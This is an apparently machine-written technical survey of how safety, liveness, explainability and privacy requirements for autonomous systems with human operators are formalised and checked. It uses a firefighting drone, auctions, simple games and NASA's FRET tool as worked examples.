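# Specifying and verifying explainability and rule compliance in autonomous systems with human operators

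## Safety, liveness and the requirements that go beyond them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers first applied it to ordinary programs and now also apply it to autonomous systems such as drones, driverless cars and care robots. These machines choose many of their own actions, often with a human operator who supervises them, directs them or shares the controls. Since the 1970s, most work on formal verification has concerned two kinds of requirement: that the system never does a particular bad thing, and that it eventually does a particular good thing.

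Systems that work among people should also be explainable, meaning that the people who depend on them can understand their behaviour, and should follow the legal, ethical and social rules that apply where they work. Both requirements are hard to state precisely enough to check. The type of mathematical object each requirement is determines which tools can check it and what a successful check establishes.

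### A firefighting drone

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, illustrates the differences with a firefighting drone at a warehouse. The drone looks for a possible fire with a thermal camera, works out the exact location and reports it to a human teleoperator (an operator who works from a distance), and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. It sends video of the building to the teleoperator, and bystanders who appear in the footage may have a legal or ethical claim to privacy. The drone can warn them with an alarm, but sounding a loud alarm right beside someone is a social offence.

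Four requirements for this drone, in plain words, are:

- The drone never sprays a person.
- The drone eventually reports every fire it detects.
- When the drone starts filming with a bystander nearby, it sounds a warning within two seconds.
- When the drone aborts a mission, the operator knows why.

The warning rule is one of the York team's rules. The reporting rule restates one of the drone's tasks, and the rules on spraying and aborting add to the scenario.

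### Traces and temporal logic

Engineers reason about such requirements using a model of the drone. A common choice is a transition system, which has a set of states, one or more initial states, and, for each state, the states that can come next. Labels record which basic facts hold at each step, such as "camera on" or "person nearby". A run of the system is an infinite sequence of states, and the matching sequence of labels is its trace. Real missions end, so by convention the final state repeats for ever. The model then amounts to a set of traces, one for each possible course of events.

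To model several interacting parties, *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) adds to the transition system a list of the facts each party can observe and a list of the actions each party controls. The rule about the operator's knowledge has no meaning without the list of observations, which the rules on spraying, reporting and warning do not use.

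Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about traces. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, credits Amir Pnueli with introducing it to computer science in 1977. Its two basic symbols are □, read "always", and ◇, read "eventually". The formula □p is true at a given step if p holds at that step and at every later one, and ◇p is true if p holds at that step or at some later one. The symbols combine. A standard example, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes with the letters G and F in place of the two symbols, is

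□(a → ◇b)

This formula is true of a trace if, whenever a holds, b holds at the same step or a later one. If a is "fire detected" and b is "report sent", the formula is the drone's reporting rule. A system satisfies a formula of this kind if all its traces do.

### Safety and liveness

The names "safety" and "liveness" come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). When a program's processes run at once, they can interleave in too many ways to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs. Lamport defined a safety property as one that "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property as one that states that something must happen. Lamport separated the two because they need quite different proof techniques.

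Rigorous definitions followed. Lamport supplied one for safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied one for liveness a year later. Alpern and Schneider treat a property P as a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. P is a safety property if every unacceptable trace σ goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

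Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β ranges over all infinite sequences of states. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α is ever beyond rescue:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

The spraying rule is a safety property because once the water has hit someone, no later event makes the run acceptable. The reporting rule is a liveness property because the report could still come after any point at which the recording stops. This classification depends on β ranging over all sequences, including those the drone cannot produce. A drone that has crashed into the warehouse will report nothing more, but the recording up to the crash can still be extended by a sequence that contains the report, so the recording alone does not refute the rule.

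The same definitions explain what a runtime monitor, a program that watches a system as it operates, can and cannot do. A monitor sees only the finite part of the run that has happened so far. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) note that this is enough to detect the violation of a safety property but never enough to establish conclusively that a liveness property has failed. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, characterises the two classes by the same contrast: a finite observation can falsify a property "always for safety, never for liveness". A monitor still cannot confirm a safety property, since a drone that has flown a thousand hours without spraying anyone may spray someone in the next minute.

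Safety requirements alone are not enough. A drone that never takes off sprays and films nobody, so it satisfies both the spraying rule and the warning rule. The review article *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives an equivalent example for cars, where the safest way to join a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but this is impractical on a busy road.

Many properties belong to neither class. For example, a rule might say that the drone may not spray until the operator has confirmed the fire, and that the confirmation must eventually come. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, and the rule combines them. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is likewise the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

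Their proof uses topology, but the argument also works in plain terms. Given a property P, let C contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. C includes P. It is a safety property because any trace outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so no continuation of that beginning is in C. Let L contain every trace except those that are in C but not in P. The traces in both C and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

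The theorem is useful because the two parts can be proved by different methods. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that decreases as the system works and cannot decrease forever, so the good thing must happen before the quantity can decrease no further. Being able to split a property in two is less significant by itself, since Alpern and Schneider also showed that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that the system has more than one state.

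### What a deadline changes

The warning rule is a safety property because it has a deadline. Once the drone has filmed for two seconds without a warning, it has broken the rule, and an alarm at the third second cannot undo the violation. Getir Yaman and colleagues first write the rule without a time limit. That version is a liveness property, because it requires only that the alarm eventually sound, and a drone that has filmed silently for any length of time could still comply. They then add the two-second limit because, if the warning comes late, the recording may already have violated the bystander's privacy.

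*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) examined this shift and found that a requirement to respond within a fixed time behaves like a safety requirement, provided that time keeps advancing. A model breaks that condition if it allows infinitely many events in the first second after filming starts. The alarm never sounds in such a run, but the clock never reaches two seconds, so the violation doesn't show up at any finite point. No physical drone can behave this way, so the modeller has to rule such runs out, or count time in discrete ticks and require that the ticks keep coming.

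Adding a deadline to the reporting rule would make it a safety property too. For most purposes this would be an improvement, because a report that arrives too late is of no use to the fire brigade. An open-ended "eventually" makes sense where nobody can justify a specific deadline, as might be the case for a drone that has to regain radio contact through smoke.

### The operator knows why

The rule about aborted missions is different. In each of two example runs, the drone takes three steps and then stays at its base. The operator's screen shows only the drone's current activity.

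| Step | Run A | Run B | Operator's screen in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone films the warehouse | The drone films the warehouse | "Filming" |
| 2 | The battery becomes critical | A bystander walks under the drone | "Filming" |
| 3 | The drone aborts and flies home | The drone aborts and flies home | "Mission aborted" |

In the standard formal account, which later work on explainability builds on, a person knows a statement when it is true in every run that the person cannot tell apart from the actual one. If run A happened, the operator cannot tell it apart from run B, in which the battery was fine, so the operator does not know that the battery was the cause. Likewise, if run B happened, the operator does not know that the bystander was the cause.

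No set of acceptable traces can capture this rule. Suppose one did. A drone that can only produce run A satisfies the rule, because an abort then has just one possible cause, so run A must be in the set. By the same reasoning, run B must be in the set. A drone that can produce both runs, and no others, would then have only acceptable traces and would have to pass. But that drone breaks the rule, because when both runs are possible, its operator cannot tell what caused an abort.

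*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named requirements of this kind. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it when all the system's traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty (the collection of all its subsets), but some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, as the drone example shows. The paper's main examples come from computer security, where a typical rule is that nothing a user with secret clearance does may affect what an ordinary user sees. Checking a run against that rule requires comparing it with another run, with the secret actions removed, to see whether the two look the same to the ordinary user.

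The obvious remedy for the drone is to show the reason for the abort on the screen, which need not change how it flies. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) illustrates this point with two models of a hiring system that have the same states and transitions. An applicant gets an offer when their attributes match what the recruiter wants in that round. The applicant sees the recruiter's preference after the decision in the first model but never in the second. The applicant can enforce the same outcomes in both models, but a rejected applicant can learn what would have led to an offer only in the first.

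A monitor that observes only the current run is of limited use here, because nothing visibly goes wrong in run A. The monitor has no access to run B unless it also has a model of what else the drone could have done.

Engineers call a requirement functional if it states what the task is, and non-functional if it states how, or under what constraints, the system does it. Getir Yaman and colleagues class social, legal and ethical rules as non-functional, and many would class explainability the same way. The label is useful for organising a project, but it does not determine a requirement's logical type. Among the drone's non-functional requirements, the spraying rule is a safety property, the warning rule is a safety property with its deadline and a liveness property without it, and the rule about the operator's knowledge is a hyperproperty. Changing a few words can change the type. In Clarkson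 and Schneider's example, "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property, while "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough of the others are fast. Anyone choosing a checking tool therefore has to work out the logical type from the requirement's exact wording.

### Checking and refining a design

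Model checking automatically searches all the behaviours of a model for one that violates a requirement. If the search finds none, the model satisfies the requirement. If it finds one, the tool returns it as a counterexample, and the engineers use it to correct the design or, quite often, the requirement. For a safety property, the tool looks for a path from an initial state to a bad one. For a liveness property, it looks for a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever without the good thing happening, which Ehlers and Finkbeiner describe as the more complicated search. For the rule about the operator's knowledge, the counterexample is a pair of runs such as A and B. The difficulty of checking hyperproperties depends on their form. According to Finkbeiner, checking is easiest when a requirement uses only "for every run", and each switch between "for every run" and "there is a run"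 makes it exponentially harder. If each abort has a single cause, the drone's rule is in the easiest class, because it requires only that, for every two runs that look the same to the operator up to an abort, the cause is the same.

Refinement is the step from a loose design to a more specific one. Clarkson and Schneider define it by inclusion, so that one specification refines another if the other permits every behaviour it permits. Programmers can therefore work in stages, because a trace property that holds for every trace of the loose design still holds when some traces are removed. Hyperproperties may not survive refinement. Suppose a privacy rule forbids the drone to reveal, by aborting, that a bystander was present. A drone that can produce both run A, where it aborts because of a flat battery, and run B, where it aborts because of a bystander, complies because an abort could mean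 either. If an engineer then fits a better battery and eliminates run A, the new design refines the old one, but every abort now reveals a bystander. The same change tells the operator why the drone aborted. In this simple form, a requirement that the operator know the reason survives any refinement, because removing runs leaves fewer for the operator to confuse. But if an explanation must also state what would have led to a different outcome, as it does for Finkbeiner and Siber, a refinement that removes the alternative run can also remove the explanation.

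### When a person shares control

Designers cannot control what a human operator does, yet the requirements must hold whatever the operator does. Ehlers and Finkbeiner illustrate the difficulty with a coffee machine. Whenever someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either brew eventually or signal a failure at once, and whenever someone presses the emergency button, it must never brew again. Since the emergency button may be pressed at any moment, the only machine sure to meet both rules is one that answers every request for coffee with a failure signal. A drone that its operator can ground at any time can have the same problem. The usual solution is to prove the requirement only for operators who behave within stated limits, and *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* explains why those limits are hard to specify. People grow less careful with a machine as they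 get used to it, and they may give it less input as they come to trust it. They also differ so much in age, ability and background that no model of a typical person exists. Where control is shared, the designer must also decide when the machine should step in, which requires estimating whether the person is able to do the task and how tired they are. An operator can also be wrong about what the machine is currently doing, which is known as mode confusion, so that a sensible command has a dangerous effect even though the machine meets every requirement on its own behaviour.

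## Explainability as knowledge the system makes available

The firefighting drone's operator knows why a mission ended if the cause is the same in every run that looks the same on the operator's screen. Finkbeiner and colleagues generalize this idea, defining a system as explainable if it exposes enough information for those who interact with it to know what caused an outcome. Engineers can specify and check this flow of information with the same logical methods that computer security research uses to prevent unwanted flows. They can also check, on the same model, that the system does not reveal what should stay private.

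### Observation and knowledge

The definition applies to agents, meaning any parties that observe and act, such as an operator, a bidder in an auction or another machine. The observation map Ω lists the basic facts Ω(a) that each agent a can see. The drone's operator, for example, can see only the words on the screen. Two traces are indistinguishable for a up to step i if they agree on every fact in Ω(a) at every step up to i.

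The knowledge modality K_a, read "agent a knows that", rests on this comparison:

An agent a knows φ at step i of trace π, written K_a φ, if φ holds at step i on every trace of the system that a cannot distinguish from π up to step i.

Because the comparison covers the whole history, an operator who saw a low-battery warning ten minutes ago still counts as knowing about it. Logicians call this synchronous perfect recall, meaning that the agent remembers every observation and always knows how many steps have passed.

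### Causes as minimal changes to actions

Knowing why something happened also requires a notion of cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues use temporal causes, which describe how the actions in a run would have had to differ for the outcome not to occur. Suppose the outcome ψ occurs at step i of the trace π, and let A be the set of actions that may vary. The cause is then a set of alternative courses of action:

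Cause(ψ, π, i, A) = all ρ such that ψ holds at step i on every system trace σ that is at least as close to π as ρ is

A trace σ is at least as close to π as ρ is if σ matches π on all actions outside A and differs from π on an action in A only where ρ does too. So ρ belongs to the cause if ψ still happens after every subset of the changes that lead from π to ρ, including all of them together. The smallest sets of changes that remove ψ determine the boundary of the cause.

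Suppose the operator orders the drone to fly over a bystander at step 2 and again at step 3. Suppose also that either order alone is enough to make the drone abort, and that no other order would have prevented the abort. The drone still aborts if only one of the two orders is removed, so a simple test that removes one order at a time finds no cause. The temporal cause is that the operator gave the order at step 2 or at step 3, because removing both orders is the only way to prevent the abort.

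### The requirement, symbol by symbol

The general form of the requirement is

□(ψ → ∃X. K_a(X causes ψ))

The opening, "□(ψ →", applies the rest of the formula at every step where the outcome ψ occurs. "∃X" means there is a set X of courses of action, and "K_a(X causes ψ)" means that X is exactly the cause of ψ on every run that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one.

The quantifier ∃X must come before K_a so that the same X is the cause on all those runs. If the order were reversed, the formula would require only that each of those runs has some cause, and a system could satisfy it without giving the agent any information.

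Each version of the requirement lets the cause range over a different set of actions:

| Version | Actions that may vary | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causal explainability (ICE) | The agent's own | What the agent could have done differently |
| External causal explainability (ECE) | Those of all other agents | What the others could have done differently |
| Full causal explainability (FCE) | Everyone's | How the outcome depended on all actions together |

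Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the full version implies the other two. An agent who knows how an outcome depended on everyone's actions can work out how it depended on the actions of any group.

Whether the drone satisfies its rule about aborted missions depends on which version is used. If the operator has no influence on aborts, no change to the operator's actions would prevent one. The internal cause is then "whatever the operator did" in every run, and the drone passes ICE even if its screen reads only "Mission aborted". The rule needs the external version, with the battery and the bystander modelled as agents whose actions can vary.

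In a deterministic system, where the same actions always have the same result, an agent who can explain an outcome also knows that it occurred, but with unmodelled randomness the agent may know only that chance could have produced it. To include the chance event in the explanation, a modeller can add an agent that flips coins, so that the requirement also covers the results of the flips.

### The Dutch auction

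Finkbeiner and colleagues apply the definition to a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls, so the earliest bid is the highest and wins. If several bidders tie for the earliest bid, the model picks the winner at random. The outcome to be explained is that the auction has just closed and Bidder 1 has not won.

In the blind auction, Bidder 1 cannot see the other bids. The following two runs then look identical to Bidder 1:

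| Step | Early rival | Late rival | What Bidder 1 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auction opens | The auction opens | Auction open |
| 2 | Bidder 2 bids | Nobody bids | Auction open |
| 3 | Nobody bids | Bidder 2 bids | Auction open |
| 4 | Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 1 bids | Auction open, own bid |
| 5 | Bidder 2 wins | Bidder 2 wins | Auction closed, no win |

With the early rival, Bidder 1 lost because they had not bid by step 2. With the late rival, a bid at step 3 would still have given them a chance of winning. No single X is the cause in both runs, so the blind auction fails ICE.

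The public auction shows every bid to everyone, so Bidder 1 can tell the two runs apart, and the auction passes all three versions. Bidder 1 can see everything except how the model breaks ties. This does no harm, because a bidder who tied for first and lost knows that their bids were as good as they could be and that chance decided the outcome.

The cost of the public auction is privacy, which the same logic can express:

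□ ¬K_Bidder 1(b₂)

Here b₂ means that Bidder 2 is bidding, and the formula requires that Bidder 1 never know this. The public auction violates the formula, but the blind auction satisfies it because, when Bidder 2 bids, Bidder 1 cannot tell whether the bid came from Bidder 2 or Bidder 3, or whether anyone bid at all.

A third design keeps the bids hidden but broadcasts a signal when the first bid comes in. In the run with the early rival, Bidder 1 hears the signal at step 2 and knows that they would have had to bid by then. With at least three bidders, the signal doesn't reveal who made the bid, so this auction satisfies both ICE and the privacy requirement. With only two, a bidder who hears the signal without having bid knows that the other one did.

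| Auction | Internal | External | Full | Bids private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| First bid announced | Yes | No | No | Only with three or more bidders |

The auction with the signal fails the external version because that version requires more detail. In one of the paper's runs, Bidder 2 bids at steps 2 and 3, Bidder 3 bids at step 3, and Bidder 1 bids at step 4 and loses. Bidder 1 would have won only if all three rival bids had been absent, so the external cause is that at least one of them took place. The signal announces only the first of these bids.

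The privacy formula also gives limited protection, because it hides the bids that Bidder 2 makes but not the fact that Bidder 2 is holding back. Until the signal sounds, Bidder 1 knows that nobody has bid, including Bidder 2. Hiding this as well would require adding □ ¬K_Bidder 1(¬b₂), which the auction with the signal would not satisfy.

Finkbeiner and colleagues checked all three designs with a prototype on a laptop-class processor. Each explainability check took about one second with two bidders and between 7 and 10.5 seconds with five, while no privacy check took much more than one second. The time for explainability checks roughly doubled with each extra bidder because the model grows exponentially. If that trend continued, a check with 20 bidders would take days or weeks.

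### Two games

In the model of Rock Paper Scissors, players see their own pick and whether they drew or lost, but not the other player's pick. The game still satisfies all three versions of the explainability requirement. Rock loses only to paper, so a player who loses with rock can work out that the opponent picked paper and that scissors would have won. For the same reason, the game fails a privacy requirement that a player must not learn, except in a draw, that the opponent picked paper.

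Some people play with a fourth pick, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. A player who loses with rock can no longer tell whether the opponent picked paper, which scissors would have beaten, or the well, which paper would have beaten. The extended game fails ICE and the full version, but it satisfies the privacy requirement. It still passes the external version, since players know which opposing picks their own would have beaten. Each check took about a second or less.

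The last experiment used a cooperative form of Matching Pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and they all win if every coin matches. With two players, a player who sees that they lost knows that changing their own coin would have won the game. With three, a losing player who chose heads cannot tell whether both others chose tails, in which case switching would have won, or only one did. Without further information, the game satisfies the three versions only when there are two players.

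Finkbeiner and colleagues then added a blame signal that a player receives when their coin is the only one that does not match. With this signal, the game passes ICE for any number of players. But a player who receives the signal also learns everyone else's coin, so the game no longer satisfies the requirement that a player who has not won must not know Player 2's coin. Without the signal, the game satisfies this requirement when there are more than two players.

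The researchers describe the tension between explainability and privacy as inherent. Their examples support only the narrower conclusion that an explanation always rules out some runs an agent had considered possible, and that whether this exposes a secret depends on how many remain. In the auction, a third bidder is enough to protect Bidder 2, but the blame signal leaves only one possibility, so adding players doesn't help. All of this evidence comes from small models of games. Finkbeiner and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: finding general rules for the trade-off, and automatically adding the smallest set of observations that makes a system explainable without giving up privacy.

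### How the check works

The logic behind these requirements is YLTL², where the Y stands for "why". It extends linear temporal logic with the knowledge modality, past-time operators, and the quantifier ∃X over sets of traces. This quantifier is the main obstacle to automatic checking, because when a logic allows such quantifiers without restriction, no algorithm can decide for every model and formula whether the model satisfies the formula.

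YLTL² allows X to appear only in statements of the form "X causes ψ". At any given step of a given run, the cause is one definite set, so the checker does not have to search for a suitable X. It has to confirm that the cause is the same set on all the runs that the agent cannot tell apart, and it can do this for one course of action at a time:

for every ρ, either ρ is in the cause on all of these runs, or ρ is in the cause on none of them

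If every ρ passes, the causes are equal. The formula now quantifies over single traces, and it can be translated into quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), which extends temporal logic with "for every p" and "there is a p", where p is a new basic fact. The translation gives each run its own copy of the model's states and facts, and the copy may change only as the model's transitions allow. "Agent a knows φ" then becomes "φ holds for every copy that obeys the transitions and has matched the current run on everything agent a can see". Sistla, Vardi and Wolper showed in 1987 that an algorithm can decide whether a QPTL formula is satisfiable. No program does this for QPTL directly, so the experiments used AutoHyper, a model checker for hyperproperties.

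The method works only for a fragment of YLTL². Within the scope of ∃X, a formula may use "and", "next", "always", their past-time counterparts and K_a, but not "or", and the outcome to be explained must be an ordinary temporal formula without K_a or causes of its own. In a preliminary version of the paper, Finkbeiner and colleagues claimed that the method was correct for the whole logic. They later published a correction with a counterexample in which "or" lets different traces rely on different choices of X, so that the checker accepts a system that does not satisfy the formula. All the requirements in the paper lie within the fragment, and the experimental results remain valid.

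In the worst case, the check needs an amount of memory given by a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The tower gets higher as a formula nests knowledge modalities and negations, or places one ∃X inside the causal statement of another. Each such nesting can add a switch between "for every run" and "there is a run". Even a single ∃X adds a switch, because ρ lies outside a cause if there is a run at least as close without the outcome.

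The three explainability requirements have little nesting, and their form stays fixed as the model grows. In Matching Pennies with up to 12 players, the time to check them grew only polynomially with the size of the model. The number of players is still a problem because each added player doubles the number of transitions, which reaches 4,096 with 12 players.

A successful check shows that the agent could know the cause, but it does not output the cause in a readable form, which has to be constructed separately. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), by Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, analyses an existing method that builds the cause as an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces that make up the cause. The upper bound on the automaton's size is roughly exponential in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the size of the formula for the outcome.

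### Lewis's counterfactuals

Finkbeiner and Siber also use the abbreviation ICE, but for a different requirement, internal counterfactual explainability. It belongs to YLTL, the simpler logic on which YLTL² builds. For an applicant a in their hiring system, it reads

□(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The large ⋁ means "for at least one pair of attributes α, β that the applicant could have had". The arrow ◇→ comes from the philosopher David Lewis and means that if α and β had been true, there might have been an offer. More precisely, of the runs in which α and β hold, at least one of those closest to the actual run contains an offer. Lewis's full definition also covers cases with no closest run. For example, suppose a drone reports its position at every step, and someone asks what would have happened if it had eventually stopped. For every run in which it stops, there is a closer one in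 which it stops later, so no run is closest.

The counterfactual requirement is met if the agent knows of one change that might have led to a different outcome, whereas causal ICE requires the agent to know the complete cause. For example, in Rock Paper Scissors with the well, a player who loses with rock does not know which pick would have won, but does know that paper would have avoided the loss, because it draws against paper and beats the well. Every other losing pick also has an alternative that the player knows would have avoided the loss. The extended game therefore meets the counterfactual requirement if the outcome to avoid is a loss, although it fails the causal one. The counterfactual requirement may be enough for an operator who wants to know what to do next time, but an accident investigator would probably need the causal one.

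YLTL can express further variations. Under the weak version, applicants need to know only that some combination of attributes would have led to an offer, not which one. The general version also accepts explanations that refer to the recruiter's preferences, which matters if the recruiter wants an accountant and the applicant cannot become one. Each agent has their own measure of which runs are close, so a modeller can exclude runs where the applicant's gender differs and leave only changes the applicant could make. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking is decidable for all of YLTL on finite models, but the worst-case complexity is again a tower of exponentials, and they report no implementation.

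### Sufficient reasons

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) adapts two kinds of explanation already used for neural networks. A sufficient reason is a set of input events in a run that together guarantee the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is another run of the system in which the outcome does not occur, and a minimal one differs from the actual run as little as possible.

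Their example is a biased arbiter that controls access to a shared resource and never grants User 2 access once User 1 has made a request. In a run where both users request access at every step, User 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason why User 2 never gets access. The minimal contrastive explanation for why User 1 gets access at some point is a run in which User 1 never makes a request.

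Some outcomes have no minimal set of events that explains them. For example, User 1 gets access infinitely often because User 1 makes infinitely many requests, but removing the earliest request always leaves enough. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow a reason to be a temporal property, in this case "User 1 requests access again and again". They prove that there is always exactly one minimal temporal reason, which is the weakest property of the inputs that guarantees the outcome. To compute it, one takes all the system's runs that have the outcome and keeps only their inputs.

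Checking whether a given set of events or a given property is a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, as is checking a minimal contrastive explanation. Both problems are therefore about as hard as ordinary model checking of linear temporal logic. The paper's introduction extends the result to minimal sufficient reasons, but for minimal sets of events the proofs show only that the problem is PSPACE-hard, with a doubly exponential upper bound. In tests on seven small examples with hard-coded inputs, the prototype checked each temporal reason in about 0.4 seconds.

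These problems take less computation because they are easier. They involve no observation map and no K_a, so the explanation is for someone who can see the whole run and has the model, such as an engineer studying a counterexample. The explanation does not establish that an operator with a partial view could reach the same conclusion. Finkbeiner and colleagues expect their approach could be adapted to other forms of explanation, such as showing the agent an alternative run.

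### An agent with perfect memory and inference

The main objection to the knowledge-based view is that K_a assumes an agent that remembers every observation, knows the complete model of the system and draws every conclusion that follows. Human operators do none of these things reliably. A person might manage the inference in Matching Pennies, but a drone's model can have thousands of states.

The definition also does not account for information overload. Giving an agent more to observe can only shrink the set of runs it cannot tell apart, so a system that satisfies one of these explainability requirements still satisfies it when anything is added to the display. A drone that streams its entire sensor log to the operator would pass if the log determines the cause, even if nobody could read it at that speed. The designer has a reason to show less only if there is a separate requirement, such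 as privacy.

This makes a failed check more informative than a successful one. If even a perfect reasoner cannot determine the cause from what the system shows, an operator with the same information cannot either. A successful check establishes only that the information is there, and experiments with users are needed to find out whether people draw the right conclusion from it. For privacy, the assumption is conservative, since a real bidder cannot infer more than a perfect reasoner from the same observations. But K_a captures only what an agent knows with certainty. The auction would still count as private if Bidder 1 were almost sure that Bidder 2 made the first bid, perhaps because Bidder 3 rarely bids early.

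Finkbeiner and Siber write that "we do not analyze explanations, but explainability", and they set aside which explanations are relevant to a human user and how to present them. They also hold that no definition of explainability is correct for every context, and offer the logic as a language for engineers to state the definition they need. Finkbeiner and colleagues likewise treat building a system that explains itself as a separate problem. A drone could satisfy the external version by showing a numeric error code on the operator's screen, as long as each code corresponds to one cause.

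## Explainability as explanations delivered correctly and on time

A numeric error code can make the cause of an abort available to the drone's operator, but someone still has to design a message the operator can use. Many engineers treat that message as a system output, like a motor command or an alarm. They can then specify what triggers it, what it contains, who receives it and how soon it must arrive, and check much of this as they would any other behaviour.

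Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, write an explainability requirement as a triple ⟨X, G, C⟩. X is the thing to explain (the explanandum), G is the group of people who need the explanation, and C is the context in which the system operates. The system meets the requirement if it can produce an explanation that lets any member of G understand X in C. For an aborted mission, for example, X is the abort, G is the operator, and C includes the battery level and whether anyone is nearby. The triple contains no deadline, but engineers can add one in a language for timed requirements.

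### From a sentence to a formula

In this style, the rule that the operator must know why the drone aborted is written as "When the mission aborts, the system shall tell the operator the cause within three seconds."

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) turns sentences like this into temporal logic. Engineers write them in FRETISH, a restricted English whose fields come in a fixed order. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

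| Field | What it specifies | Drone requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating modes in which the requirement applies | (left out: all modes) |
| Condition | The trigger | Upon aborted |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Drone |
| Shall | That this is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | (left out) |
| Timing | When the response must come | within 3 seconds |
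| Response | What must become true | satisfy cause_told |

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, print the formula that FRET generates for a sentence of the same shape. With the drone's facts put in, it reads

□((¬aborted ∧ ○aborted) → ○◇[0,3] cause_told) ∧ (aborted → ◇[0,3] cause_told)

The symbol ○ means "at the next step", and ◇[0,3] means "now or within three time units". The first half of the formula covers each change from not aborted to aborted, with the time limit starting at the first aborted step. The second half covers a run that begins with an abort. The formula takes this form because "Upon" applies the requirement at the moment the condition becomes true. With "Whenever", the requirement would apply at every step the drone spent in the aborted state, and the drone would have to repeat its message every few seconds.

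The deadline makes the formula a safety property, so a runtime monitor can detect a late message. Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025) formalised a drone's requirements in FRET partly to obtain formulas for such monitoring. But FRET counts time in steps, so "immediately" means only that the response holds at the same step as the trigger. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that this does not establish an instant response in the physical robot.

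### Requirements for a dressing robot

Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET on a robot that helps people dress. They turned 146 English requirements, which earlier researchers had derived from a hazard analysis of the robot, into 117 distinct requirements in FRETISH. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot to settle what unclear phrases meant.

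Much of that effort went into timing. In one requirement, "in a timely manner" became 30 seconds, based on the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. Engineers have to choose a number when they use FRET, but they can't use FRET to determine which number is right. The same is true of the drone's three seconds.

Explanations fall under communication and decision support, a category with 35 of the 117 requirements. Only one of the 35 has a time limit in seconds or steps, and four have no timing field. FRET interprets a missing timing field as "eventually", so these four set no deadline for a message unless their scope ends.

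Twelve of the 35 use "before", which requires a message to precede a later event rather than meet a time limit. For example, when the dressing robot detects a problem with its task, it must notify the user and ask for input before it continues. A drone could similarly have to report the cause of an abort before it takes off again. FRET does not require the later event to happen, so a drone that stays on the ground would never have to report. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) counts this weaker reading as an advantage for requirements about communication because it was closer to their intended meaning. For the drone, an engineer would probably want both the ordering and the deadline.

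FRET can also check whether any implementation could meet all the requirements in a set. Here it found a conflict between rules about communication. One rule required the robot to confirm ambiguous or risky commands immediately. Others required it to use several channels, such as speech and another kind of input, before confirming a command when speech was incomplete or background noise drowned it out. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a revised rule but do not report whether it removed the conflict.

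Engineers can save some of this work by reusing patterns, which are template requirements with blanks to fill in. Taylor, Mavridou, Farrell and Dennis formalised explainability patterns in FRET in *Explainability Pattern Specifications for Human-Robot Teamwork* (2025). That year, Taylor and other colleagues also published a case study on eliciting explainability requirements in the nuclear industry. In an earlier nuclear study, Taylor's group presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other.

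### Where the cause comes from

A requirement to report the cause helps little unless the drone can work out the cause. MAB-EX, a framework that Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this in a four-stage loop. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether anything needs explaining, builds an explanation, and delivers it to the recipient. If the drone turns back early, the monitoring stage records the change of course and the battery reading. The analysis stage detects that the operator did not order the abort, the building stage finds the reason, and the delivery stage displays it on the operator's screen.

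The building stage relies on an explanation model, which links each action of the system to its possible reasons. Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with the entry

because(C, and(x₂, y₂))

Here C is an emergency brake, x₂ is an obstacle in the way and y₂ is an obscured sensor. In words, the robot braked because an obstacle was in the way and a sensor was obscured.

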